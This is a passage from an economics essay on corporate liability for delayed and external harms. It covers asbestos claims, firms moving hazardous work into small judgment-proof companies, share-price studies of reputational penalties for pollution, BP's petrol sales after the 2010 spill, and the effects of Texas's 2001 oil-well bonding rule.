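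The number of claims overstates the number of sick people. By the late 1990s, more than 90% of new claims each year were for conditions other than cancer, and RAND found signs that most of these claimants could still carry out their daily activities. White cites estimates that between two-thirds and nine-tenths of all claimants had no impairment.

American asbestos consumption fell from 750,000 tonnes in 1974 to about 25,000 in 1994. The lawsuits, the new federal limits and Selikoff's findings all came within about ten years of each other, so it is hard to say which contributed most to the decline. Europe offers a rough comparison. White reports that few European victims received compensation, consumption there declined more slowly, and the mesothelioma death rate in 1998 was 1.85 per 100,000 people, against 1.0 in the United States. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits made some difference,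 although Europeans had also been exposed to more asbestos to begin with.

### How delay weakens liability

A court can make a company pay for harm it did 30 years earlier, but this deters the company only if its managers expected at the time that it would have to pay. Epstein thought asbestos producers had no reason to expect this. The only asbestos lawsuit he found from the 1940s was against an employer that had failed to ventilate its factory, and nothing in it suggested that the asbestos supplier could be liable. He thought that if producers had foreseen the law of the 1970s, they would have built up reserves and there would have been fewer victims. His argument partly excuses the managers, but it also means that liability could have done little to make them careful.

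Even managers who foresaw the damages would have given them little weight. At 10% interest, a company needs to set aside only about $57,000 now to pay $1 million in 30 years. Buyers who knew of the danger might discount their own future illness in the same way, so discounting is not in itself a flaw. The larger problem is that much can change before the company has to pay.

By the time the harm appears, the people who made the decisions will probably have left the company. Calhoun and Hiller (1988) found that none of the senior figures in Johns-Manville's original concealment was still alive. Later executives had little reason to settle expensive cases while they were in office. From the mid-1960s on, no change in the company's ordinary operations could have prevented most of the harm it later had to pay for, because the workers had already inhaled the dust.

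The company may also have closed by the time the harm appears. Suppose a firm has a 3% chance each year of closing with nothing left for victims. Its chance of lasting 30 years is about 40%, so it will count only about 40% of the damages it would owe then. In the tool example, the guard was worth fitting only for someone who counted at least 60% of the harm. Johns-Manville was unusual in lasting so long. Calhoun and Hiller observe that its size helped it hide the danger but later made it a practical source of compensation, while smaller firms tend not to survive.

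When the main producers went bankrupt, the victims' lawyers looked for other companies to sue. RAND found defendants in 75 of the 83 industries in the federal classification. White's examples include the baby-food maker Gerber, which was sued because its factories contained asbestos. RAND points out that if companies that contributed so little to the harm must pay much of the compensation, executives may conclude that the damages have little to do with how they behave.

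### Moving the hazard to a smaller firm

A company that does foresee the lawsuits can instead let another company do the dangerous work. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, describe how in 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees. Two years later, federal officials found the plant so contaminated that they ordered its removal. They also fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, which the company, then worth $32, never paid.

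Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that companies are most tempted to avoid liability for diseases that appear late, because the damages are large and the delay gives companies many ways to avoid paying them. For example, a small contractor can do the hazardous work, pay out its profits and close before anyone falls ill.

Ringleb and Wiggins tested this by comparing how often workers in each American industry were exposed to proven or suspected carcinogens with how many small firms entered that industry between 1967 and 1980. Companies' potential liability to workers had risen sharply in the early 1970s. Small firms entered the more hazardous industries at a much higher rate, and the researchers estimated that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the whole economy by roughly 20%.

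The effect is surprisingly large, and the pattern has other possible explanations. The new federal safety and environmental agencies also date from the early 1970s, and if small firms found the agencies' rules easier to escape, that too would have drawn them into hazardous industries. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) point out that small firms could gain market share even if no large company handed over any work. A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it causes has lower expected costs than one that can, so it can undercut its larger rivals.

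In their model, liability instead favours large firms if doubling a firm's size at least halves its accident rate per unit of capital, for the same safety spending per unit. They also cite a 1992 study by Jay Barney, Frances Edwards and Al Ringleb that found more direct evidence of companies giving up hazardous stages of production, but it used the same data.

Research on toxic spills supports only part of the theory. Alberini and Austin (2002) compared American states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste with states that required proof of negligence. They found that strict liability made spills rarer and less severe overall, but that smaller firms were associated with more spills in the strict-liability states. Small firms there may have specialised in riskier processes. Ringleb and Wiggins's explanation implies that the number of small firms should also have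 grown, but Austin and Alberini (2001) noted in a working paper from the same project that it had not necessarily done so. In *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, Che and Spier (2008) describe the evidence beyond Ringleb and Wiggins's original study as mixed.

Oil shipping is the clearest contrary case. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress and many states greatly increased liability for spills, and observers expected the large oil companies to leave shipping to small operators with few assets. Some shipowners did put each tanker into a separate company. But *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) found that the major oil companies increased both the amount and the share of their crude oil that they carried themselves in American waters.

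Brooks attributes this to the chance that a court will make the large company pay for its contractor's accidents. In his example, an accident does 1,000 of damage. A large company that does the work carefully expects a profit of 79. If it hires a contractor with assets of only 500, the contractor will be less careful, but the two firms together will expect 86 because victims bear about half the loss. If a court makes the large company pay what the contractor cannot with probability *q*, the joint profit falls to 86 − 10*q*, and contracting out is less profitable once *q* exceeds 70%. If the damage doubles to 2,000, that threshold drops to about 57%. Heavier liability can therefore lead a company to do dangerous work itself.

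This depends on courts being able to reach the large company. An oil spill is visible at once, and investigators can find out whose oil it was while the contract is still in force. Someone who develops mesothelioma 30 years after working for a contractor may have to use the records of a business that no longer exists to prove which larger company hired the contractor. *q* is likely to be much lower in such cases, so the tanker evidence does little to weaken Ringleb and Wiggins's argument about diseases that appear late.

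## Pollution by listed companies and harm to people who are not customers

The workers who breathed asbestos dust worked for firms that bought asbestos, so in principle they could have demanded higher wages for the risk. People who fish downstream of a factory don't buy from the company that owns it, work for it or lend it money, so they have nothing to withhold if the company poisons the river.

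Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a city's storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen but doesn't make the plating worse, so the company's customers have no selfish reason to pay less.

Polinsky and Shavell treat a firm's liability to its customers separately from its liability to strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill or homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes. They consider the case for liability stronger when the victims are strangers, because the firm has no sales to lose.

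This reasoning assumes that buyers care only about themselves. Suppose all the harm from the $50 tool fell on strangers. The $6 guard would still prevent $10 of harm, so a buyer would pay for it if a stranger's loss of a dollar mattered to them at least as much as losing 60 cents themselves. In the earlier example, where only half the harm fell on strangers, 20 cents would have been enough. The outcome therefore depends on how much buyers care about strangers in practice, and on whether anybody else who deals with a polluter penalizes it.

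### Who might punish a polluter

Several economists have argued that a bad reputation does hurt polluters. Mark Cohen suggested that customers may start to doubt a firm's products if they learn that it has falsified documents or discharged waste. In 1980, for instance, prosecutors charged the chemical company FMC with giving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) false figures for its releases into a West Virginia river. A customer might wonder what else the company had misreported. Staff and suppliers who dislike pollution could demand better terms from the firm. A waste-incineration company with a poor record might have to spend more to find its next site.

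The US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, implicitly took the opposite view, that polluters lose little business. It left environmental crimes out of its 1991 guidelines for companies, and nearly all the proposals it considered afterwards set higher fines for them than for other business crimes. In the standard economic theory of penalties, an offender's total expected losses, including fines and lost business, should equal the harm it does, so higher fines for polluters make sense only if their lost business is small.

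### How to calculate a reputational penalty

The fall in share price that an event study measures partly reflects the legal costs that investors expect the company to pay. To find the reputational penalty, researchers subtract those costs:

reputational penalty = fall in market value − fines − damages − clean-up costs

If a company worth $1 billion loses 1.5% of its value, its shareholders are $15 million poorer. If legal costs account for $10 million of that loss, the reputational penalty is the remaining $5 million, and if they account for all of it, the penalty is zero. A fall in the share price after a chemical spill therefore does not by itself show that customers, or anyone else who deals with the company, minded.

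The method covers lost customers, more expensive staff and difficulty finding sites together, because each reduces future profits. But the remainder also includes any mistake investors make about the legal costs and any profit the company loses because it has to stop doing something illegal.

### 478 environmental violations

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) applied this method to 478 cases from 1980 to 2000. The 1999 paper covered 283 cases through 1991, including the 1986 rupture of a Kerr-McGee storage tank, which spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma, and New Jersey's 1990 order that PPG Industries pay $31.5 million to clean up after a chromium plant.

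According to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of the 2005 study, shares fell an average of 1.69% over two days when the press first reported an allegation, and 1.58% when it reported formal charges. The researchers were able to find the legal penalties for 148 cases. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average clean-up or compliance cost was $93.6 million, both in 2000 dollars.

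In the cases with penalty data, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, but its shares fell by only 0.62%. Subtracting the legal penalties from the fall in value therefore gives a negative estimate of the reputational penalty. This may be partly because some cases first reached the press when the company settled, and investors may have expected the legal penalty by then. Without those cases, the reputational penalty was about 20.5% of the fall in value, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

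A fifth of the loss would not be trivial, and the estimate is imprecise enough that the true share could be zero or more than a fifth. But other evidence also suggests that the loss came mainly from legal penalties. Share prices fell further when the eventual fine or damage award was larger, while the type of environmental harm made no difference. If customers had been punishing polluters, share prices would probably have fallen further for the kinds of harm that angered them most.

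The size of the clean-up bill made no difference either, which is harder to explain because clean-up was usually the larger cost. Investors may have already known about many of the contaminated sites, or been unable to estimate what the work would cost. In the 1999 paper, Karpoff and colleagues could explain very little of the variation in legal penalties. A few huge cases also dominated the averages, so the mean fine or damage award was $9.43 million while the median was $600,000.

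Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the original result. Wehrly had also worked on the original study, so the check was not fully independent. The three researchers then applied the method to more recent violations and found that share prices fell less and the average reputational penalty was again insignificant. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value, so smaller falls in share prices are what one would expect if they mainly reflect legal costs.

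A company deciding whether to pollute compares the penalty with what it would save, not with its market value, so the shrinking ratio doesn't mean that the law deters less than it did. Suppose dumping waste saves a company $5 million, does $20 million of harm, and has a one in four chance of being discovered. If customers don't react, the legal penalty must exceed $20 million to make dumping unprofitable, and must reach $80 million to make the company's expected loss equal the harm. Each dollar of business the company expected to lose if caught would reduce both figures by a dollar.

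Wehrly argues in *CEJS Fellowship Summary* that, in general, legal penalties matter more for deterrence when reputational penalties are small. *Profiting from Pollution*, a study of companies that break the US Clean Air Act, starts from the premise that nobody knows whether EPA fines are large enough.

### Misconduct that hurts customers and investors

Reputation matters far more when a company cheats the people it deals with. In a 1993 study of corporate fraud, Karpoff and Lott attributed over 90% of the total penalty to lost reputation. In accounting fraud, where the victims are investors, *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* attributes 66.6% of the fall in the company's value to lost reputation, a loss more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Much of the rest was the share price returning to where it would have been without the false accounts.

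Most studies find reputational losses only when the victims trade with the firm, according to *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017), which cites Karpoff's 2012 survey of this research. But fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides the victim. Armour and colleagues made a closer comparison by studying victims who trade with the firm and victims who don't under the same British regulators.

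Investors in this setting also had much less guessing to do about legal costs. Until about 2011, the Financial Services Authority normally published nothing about a case until it had finished investigating, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. The London Stock Exchange followed a similar practice for the smaller companies it supervised. Shareholder lawsuits were almost unknown in Britain, so investors had few further legal costs to predict.

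Armour and colleagues began with 341 announcements from 2001 to early 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped cases where news had leaked, the compensation was uncertain or other events could have moved the share price, which left 40. In 26 of these, the firm had harmed customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage investments. In the other 14, it had harmed outsiders, for example by failing to guard against money laundering.

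| Average, as % of market value | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed | All 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share price | −2.62 | +0.24 | −1.68 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Reputational loss | 2.31 | None (a gain of 0.43) | 1.41 |

Firms that harmed outsiders paid larger fines on average, yet their shares did not fall. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together. Armour and colleagues found that the loss was no larger where the misconduct had clearly been profitable, so it seems unlikely that the loss was just the profit firms gave up by ending the misconduct.

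The 14 outsider cases are a weak test of how people react to serious harm. Half of them were failures to report transactions properly, which few people outside finance would have noticed or minded. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a loss of more than 1%. The pollution studies involve graver harm, but it is much less certain what investors in those cases expected the legal costs to be. Neither the outsider cases nor the pollution studies showed a significant penalty, and the two results together are more persuasive than either alone.

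Armour and colleagues argued in a VoxEU column that regulators should set much larger penalties for wrongs against outsiders. They noted that the fines banks had since paid for misconduct involving foreign exchange and LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, were far larger than those in their sample.

### BP's petrol stations after the 2010 oil spill

Share prices only show what investors expect customers to do. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014) looks at what customers did after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in April 2010. BP's well leaked about 206 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, the largest accidental spill at sea. The petrol at BP stations was unchanged, and most drivers who bought it lived far from the Gulf.

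Barrage and colleagues compared BP stations with stations in postal areas that had no BP station, before and after the spill. They had prices for 5,526 stations and sales for 4,997. They measured prices after subtracting the wholesale cost, so these figures show the change in the stations' margins:

| Month in 2010 | Price at BP stations, cents per gallon | Sales at BP stations |
|---|---|---|
| May | −2.9 | −4.2% |
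| June | −1.5 | −7.5% |
| July | −0.3* | −5.3% |
| August | −1.4 | −6.7% |
| September | +0.5* | −1.1%* |
| October | −0.7 | −2.5% |
| November | +0.1* | −3.9% |
| December | −0.7 | −4.8% |

*Not statistically significant.

Prices had largely recovered by the autumn, after BP sealed the well, but sales were still 4.8% down in December, when the data end. The sales figures cover only drivers who paid with a fleet card, such as professional drivers and council employees, who may not behave like other motorists. But BP's own figures are similar. In CSP Daily News' *BP Moving Brand Forward*, the company's head of marketing said BP-branded sales fell 7% to 10% during the spill and were later 3% to 5% below the previous year.

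So some drivers did punish BP for harm to other people. Barrage and colleagues point out that self-interest doesn't easily explain this, much as it doesn't easily explain voting. One driver who buys fuel elsewhere has no noticeable effect on BP, and by then the oil had already spilled. They mention laboratory experiments in which people seemed to value punishing wrongdoers for its own sake.

The punishment was small, though, for a disaster that stayed in the news for months. Odwalla and Firestone lost at least half their sales when their products endangered the people who bought them. The average American station made about 16.3 cents on a gallon in 2010, so May's price cut took up to 18% of a BP station's margin. During the spill, BP stations' prices fell by an average of 1.1 cents a gallon and their sales by 4.2%. If each of BP's roughly 13,000 American stations normally sold 100,000 gallons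 a month at the average margin, they would have lost a total of about $113 million over five months. BP later agreed to pay $4 billion to settle the federal criminal case alone.

Independent dealers, rather than BP, would have borne much of that loss, because they own or lease most American petrol stations and sign long contracts to sell a particular brand. Claims Journal (2012) reported that BP's proposed settlement for businesses harmed by the spill excluded all claims by its fuel stations. Dealers could put pressure on BP by changing brands when their contracts allowed, and some apparently did. In areas where BP had advertised least, its share of stations fell by about 6% in the months after the spill.

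Advertising weakened the punishment. BP's prices fell less after the spill in places where it had advertised more, even though seeing more of the advertisements could have made drivers feel more betrayed. BP had run a campaign called "Beyond Petroleum" from 2000 to 2008, and by 2008 a third of Americans surveyed considered it a green brand.

BP might have advertised most where people already liked it, so Barrage and colleagues looked for differences in advertising unrelated to local opinion. Political campaigns crowd out other advertisements, and the law fixes election dates in advance. Areas with more elections between 2000 and 2008 had therefore seen less of BP's campaign. On this comparison, an extra $3.6 million of advertising in an area reduced the fall in price by 1.44 cents per gallon, nearly the whole effect of the spill. The researchers found no such effect on fleet-card sales.

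Barrage and colleagues suggest that BP's advertising campaign persuaded drivers to blame the blowout on bad luck, although a national commission traced it to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors. If so, a company can protect itself against public anger by advertising, without making its wells safer. They concluded that fines or taxes on pollution would probably work better than relying on customers.

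### Harm that share prices cannot show

Event studies count only violations that somebody has discovered. A company's share price does not fall if nobody discovers its dumping, or if its pollution is harmful but legal. The victims then bear the whole loss, so the measured penalties overstate what a typical polluter pays for the harm it does.

Companies that avoid polluting because they fear a scandal don't appear in the figures either. In the 1999 paper, Karpoff and colleagues cite surveys in which managers said they complied with environmental rules partly to protect their company's image. If that is true, concern for reputation could prevent some pollution even though polluters lose little by it. But managers have an obvious reason to give that answer, and other companies should gradually worry less as they see how little those that were caught lost.

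Both the 1999 and 2005 studies relied on press reports, which over-represent newsworthy cases. This should have made a reputational penalty easier to find, since violations reported in a national newspaper are more likely to anger customers. The short period is more of a problem, because a two-day fall in the share price reflects a slow loss of customers or staff only if investors foresee it. BP stations lost sales for at least eight months.

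The subtraction itself may also be too simple. In *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, Iacobucci (2014) argues that the legal penalty affects the reputational one, because people judge an offender partly by the legal penalty it could have expected. A company that pollutes despite the threat of a ruinous fine may look more reckless than one that risked a small fine. Raising fines could therefore change the reputational penalty, so a regulator can't assume that it will stay at the level researchers measured under the old fines.

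Finally, the method requires a share price, so these studies leave out every company without traded shares. Most of the companies in them could pay a fine of a few per cent of their value, so the law could penalise them when customers did not. A small private firm may have no brand for the public to boycott and too little money to pay for the damage it causes.

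## Small oil producers in Texas that could not pay for the harm they caused

In 2002 Texas had nearly 7,000 active oil and gas producers, according to the Texas House Committee on Environmental Regulation's *Interim Report 2002*. Most were small businesses with no brand or share price to protect. Refineries can use oil from a neglected well as easily as oil from any other, so customers gave these firms little reason to look after their wells.

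Much of the danger comes after a well stops producing. Its operator must then plug it, or seal it so that nothing leaks out. An unplugged well can contaminate groundwater, release methane or occasionally cause an explosion. If the operator has gone out of business, the well becomes an orphan, and the state may eventually have to plug it.

Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) measures what happened when Texas made every producer provide a financial guarantee. Its online appendix estimates that an orphan well does about $120,000 of damage on average. The figure is very rough, because about nine-tenths of it is the risk to groundwater, which is hard to value. One orphan well could therefore do more damage than many Texas producers took in each year. Two-fifths of them took in less than about $86,000 a year, and a fifth took in less than $27,000.

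### Harm beyond a firm's assets

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is the standard analysis of firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they may cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat liability for $100,000 the same as liability for $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Shavell showed that such people take too little care and engage in the dangerous activity too much.

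The $50 tool from the earlier examples shows both effects if it injures only strangers. A strictly liable maker with only $500 leaves off the $6 guard because it would save the maker just $5 in expected damages. The tool then sells for $60, which is its $50 cost plus the $10 the maker expects to pay in damages. Someone who values the tool at $65 will buy it, but the tool costs at least $66 even with the guard when all the harm to strangers is counted, so the sale does more harm than good.

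A negligence rule gives the maker more reason to take care. If the maker owes nothing once it has fitted the guard, the guard saves it the whole $10, so it will spend the $6. Under strict liability, the maker would need assets of at least $600 for the guard to be worth fitting, but under negligence $300 is enough. But the guarded tool then sells for $56, a price that leaves out the remaining $10 of expected harm, so people still buy too many.

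Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, found that oil and gas firms pollute more intensively as they get closer to financial distress. In 1990 T. R. Beard had argued that a firm facing bankruptcy might take as much care as it should, or even more, because an accident would wipe out any money it hadn't spent on safety. Van ’t Veld and colleagues replied that the owners would pay spare money to themselves as dividends before it could be lost, so each dollar spent on safety would cost them a full dollar. The 2024 finding fits this reply better than Beard's argument.

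Owners can also limit the assets a lawsuit can reach. Between 1980 and 1991, the share of ocean-going tankers in American trade owned by single-ship companies rose from 29.6% to 45.5%, according to figures that van ’t Veld and colleagues cite.

### When insurance restores care

A firm insured for all the harm it might cause would have to take all of that harm into account. But firms with few assets have little reason to buy that much coverage. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who bought a $100,000 policy would spend 70 percent of the premium on covering the $70,000 that they would never have had to pay if uninsured.

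Suppose the law makes the toolmaker buy full insurance. Ignoring administrative costs, an insurer that can check for the guard will charge $20 per tool without the guard and $10 with it. The guard now saves the maker $10 in premiums, so the maker fits one and sells the tool for $66. Buyers who value the tool at less than $66 no longer buy it, so insurance has corrected both the lack of care and the excess sales.

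An insurer that can't check whether the maker has fitted the guard has to charge the same premium either way. The guard then saves the maker nothing, so compulsory insurance can make the tool more dangerous. If the guard had cost only $4, an uninsured maker would have fitted it to protect its own $500, but a fully insured maker would have had no reason to. The premium still raises the tool's price, so people buy fewer of them, but each one is less safe.

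The law could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares the two policies using an activity with a 10% chance of doing $100 of harm. Two-thirds of people would gain $5 from the activity and the rest $15. Because the expected harm is $10, only those who would gain $15 should take part. Requiring assets of at least $50 keeps out the people who would gain $5, but it also keeps out anyone with less than $50 who would gain $15. Compulsory insurance costs $10, so it deters the people who would gain $5 and admits anyone else who can afford the premium.

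Care doesn't affect the risk in that example. Where care matters and insurers can't observe it, Shavell finds that an asset requirement may work better. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, find that when care makes an accident less severe instead of less likely, it can be best to ban the activity for people who couldn't pay for the harm.

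Shavell adds that both requirements tend to do more harm than good when the victims are a firm's own customers, who already consider what they know of the danger when deciding whether to buy. The case for the requirements is stronger when the victims are strangers, as they usually are when a well leaks.

### The Texas bond

From 1991, a Texas producer with no significant violations in the previous four years could pay a $100 fee instead of providing a financial guarantee. According to the Texas House Committee, some operators under these rules bought large numbers of idle wells, stripped and sold the equipment, then went out of business and left the wells for the state to plug.

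In 2001 the legislature required all producers to post a bond. A firm could base the amount on the depth of its wells, at $2 a foot, or on their number, from $25,000 for up to ten wells to $250,000 for more than 100. It could also deposit cash or a bank's letter of credit, or, until September 2004, pay a yearly fee of 12.5% of the bond it would otherwise have needed.

If a producer doesn't meet its obligations, the seller of its bond pays the state up to the amount of the bond and then tries to recover the money from the producer. Most sellers also demand collateral, typically worth 50% to 100% of the bond, according to *What New Mexico's Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*, by the insurance broker AssuredPartners.

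A bond seller therefore loses money mainly on producers that can't repay it, so it has good reason to check their finances before setting a price. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that premiums depended on a driller's ability to cover environmental costs and its history of safe operation. A producer with little money and a poor record would pay more, if it could get a bond at all. Because the producer still owes whatever the seller pays out, a bond should reduce its incentive to be careful by less than ordinary insurance would.

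The state required every producer to have a guarantee and set its size, while private firms decided whom to guarantee and at what price. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, treated a yearly price of 12% or more of the bond's value as unreasonable. If at least three bond sellers had refused to cover a producer for less than that, the producer could ask to pay a $1,000 fee instead. At 12%, the smallest standard bond would cost $3,000 a year, more than a tenth of the revenue of any producer in the bottom fifth.

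### Which producers left

The Commission began enforcing the rule in March 2002, applying it to each firm when its yearly licence came up for renewal. A firm that renewed in March needed a bond 11 months before one that renewed the following February. Firms couldn't choose their renewal month, and Boomhower found no significant differences in output or number of leases between firms with different months. (A lease is the right to produce from a piece of land, which may have several wells.) The schedule worked much like an experiment, because for most of a year some producers needed bonds while otherwise similar ones did not.

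Boomhower estimates that the requirement raised the yearly exit rate by five to seven percentage points, from about 10%. Most of the increase was among the smallest firms:

| Firms by output | Left in 2000 | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 (bond) | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 10.0% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 8.4% | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 6.0% | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
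| Fourth fifth | 5.0% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 5.3% | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

*Each year runs from March to the following February. The figures cover firms that were already producing before 1997.*

More of the smallest firms were already leaving in 2001, before they needed bonds, so the bond requirement can't explain all of the rise in exits since 2000. But a comparison with Louisiana, which had no such change, gives an effect of 7.5 percentage points, close to the estimates from Texas alone. A national slump in the industry is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

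The evidence on output is also strong, because Boomhower compared, in the same month, firms that already needed bonds with firms that did not yet need them. Once the requirement applied to firms in the smallest 80%, their oil and gas output fell by 4.8% on average. In the three years before and the three years after, renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output. The comparison with Louisiana is less precise because that state's production data are yearly. It suggests a 7% fall, but the margin of error runs from a 17% fall to a 3% rise.

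Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Among the smallest three-fifths of producers, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year the requirement took effect, compared with 9.0% a year in the surrounding years. For their high-quality leases, the rate rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Many of these transfers happened in the month of the owner's licence renewal or the two months before. Leases belonging to the largest fifth of producers changed hands no more often than usual.

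Some high-cost production stopped. Boomhower suggests that its cost to society, including the environmental risk, may have exceeded the value of the oil and gas.

### Orphan wells, violations and blowouts

Before the requirement, firms leaving the industry orphaned about 0.08 wells for each lease they had operated. From March 2003, when every departing firm had been through a renewal under the new rule, they orphaned about 0.025 per lease. New orphan wells fell from about 16 a month to about three. Almost all the improvement came from smaller firms, and the change among the largest fifth of firms was too small to distinguish from chance.

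This evidence is weaker than the evidence on exit and output because it mainly compares firms that left before the change with firms that left after it. Many of the weakest producers left in 2002, so those leaving later may have been more responsible anyway. Relative to Louisiana, the share of departing Texas firms that orphaned any wells fell by 4.6 percentage points, almost the same as the fall in Texas alone, but few Louisiana firms left during the period. The list of orphan wells that Boomhower obtained in 2014 also omitted those Texas had already plugged. Texas had more time to plug wells orphaned earlier, so the omissions probably make the improvement look smaller than it was.

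Violations of the rules on protecting water and plugging idle wells fell by about 23%. The drop was among small drillers, while large drillers showed no meaningful change. According to the American Economic Association, violations fell partly because practices improved and partly because the firms with the worst records left.

The 23% figure is less certain than the exit and output results. Boomhower measures it from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law. Firms had reason to start improving their records then, since bond sellers would soon examine them. But the law's passage affected every producer at once, so there was no group of not-yet-affected producers to compare them with, and the estimate is only borderline statistically significant.

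Some of the fall in violations may also be due to an earlier, narrower bonding rule. From November 2000, Texas required a bond for any well that had been idle for three years. When 117 more operators filed bonds in the first half of 2001, the Railroad Commission credited changes to its rules on idle wells. Boomhower lists other Texas rule changes, which were mostly procedural, but the list covers only 2001 and 2002 and so omits the November 2000 rule.

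Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by about 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The fall was 51% when measured against Louisiana. About half the blowout records lacked the permit number needed to link them reliably to an operator, so Boomhower used statewide totals. Those totals can't show whether the improvement came from the small firms that the law affected most.

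### Bonds much smaller than the harm

These improvements are surprising given how small the bonds were. A firm with ten wells could post a $25,000 bond, or $2,500 a well, while plugging and cleaning up one orphan well cost the state about $14,300 on average. If the bonds had worked only by putting more of the producers' money at risk, the improvements should have been smaller.

The bond sellers' screening is a likely explanation. A firm with no money and a bad record may have been unable to get even a small bond at a price it could afford, so it had to leave or sell its wells. Firms that stayed had to satisfy a bond seller, which would check their records again if they needed a new bond.

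The Railroad Commission of Texas' *Summary of Requirements and Responsibilities* still lists $25,000, $50,000 and $250,000 as the standard bond amounts, although inflation has reduced their value. The Commission's *State Well Pluggings Remaining by District* (2026) estimates the cost of plugging one well at $5,500 and another at $1,050,000. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) reports that a bond covering all of an operator's wells on federal leases in one state must now be at least $500,000, and that the government may demand more from an operator with a history of violations.

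### Wells that pass to smaller firms

In 2002 the new requirement moved Texas leases from small producers to larger ones, the reverse of what usually happens to low-value wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. It found that low-revenue wells were more likely to change hands and especially likely to go to low-revenue firms.

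About 8% of wells changed operator in a typical year, according to the NBER's summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. The gap was widest when the buyer was small. A well that a large firm had sold to a small one was about nine points less likely to be plugged than one that a large firm had kept. For a sale between small firms, the difference was about 13 points.

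Large companies may sell declining wells to small firms because small firms have lower running costs and can keep a well going after a large company would have given up on it. Consistent with this, wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production. Another explanation is that large companies sell old wells to avoid the cost of plugging them, much as Ringleb and Wiggins thought companies moved slow-acting hazards into small firms. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. A buyer that expects to go bankrupt before it has to plug the well can offer more for it than a buyer that expects to pay for the plugging.

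Lower running costs can explain why a well stays in use after a sale, but not why its new owner is less likely to plug it once it stops producing, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss. However, companies may prefer to sell the wells that are most expensive to plug, in which case some of those wells would have stayed unplugged longer even without a sale.

The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) reports that the guarantees states require are often too small to encourage plugging wells. Catherine Hausman, who co-wrote the study, argues there that new policies must cover all wells and all companies. A requirement only for large companies would give them another reason to sell their wells.

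### Whether larger bonds would drive out useful firms

New Mexico has considered a much larger requirement of $150,000 for each idle or low-producing well. Arscott (2025) opposed it on behalf of the state's independent producers in *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D.*, quoting Boomhower's acknowledgement that a bond requirement can wrongly exclude some firms. Bond sellers must cover their costs as well as their expected losses, so the price can be too high even for a firm whose production is worth more than the harm it risks.

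Firms that can't buy a bond face a bigger problem, because they must deposit the whole amount in cash. If they could otherwise earn 10% on that money, a $150,000 deposit costs them $15,000 a year, or $1,250 a month. Producers told Arscott in interviews that a simple gas well costs $1,200 to $2,000 a month to run, so the deposit could roughly double that cost. The firm would also have to pay for plugging the well before it got the deposit back. Some owners would therefore plug wells that still had oil or gas worth producing.

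Under the proposal, a firm would also need $150,000 in bonds for every well, including productive ones, if more than 15% of its wells were idle or low-producing. Arscott gives the example of a firm with ten wells, one of them idle, that needs bonds worth $400,000. If output at one more well falls far enough, the requirement jumps to $1.5 million. A flat amount also doesn't vary with how likely a firm is to default. Private bond sellers can adjust their prices for that risk, but they can't reduce the amount the state demands.

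Arscott's argument that producers have enough reasons to plug their wells anyway is less convincing. A firm that abandons wells may face fines, lose its reputation and be unable to get permits for new ones, and operators did about 95% of the plugging in New Mexico. But that figure leaves out the wells that nobody has plugged. The firms that left orphan wells in Texas were also about to close, so the threat of losing future permits meant little to them, just as the prospect of repeat business does not keep a departing seller honest.

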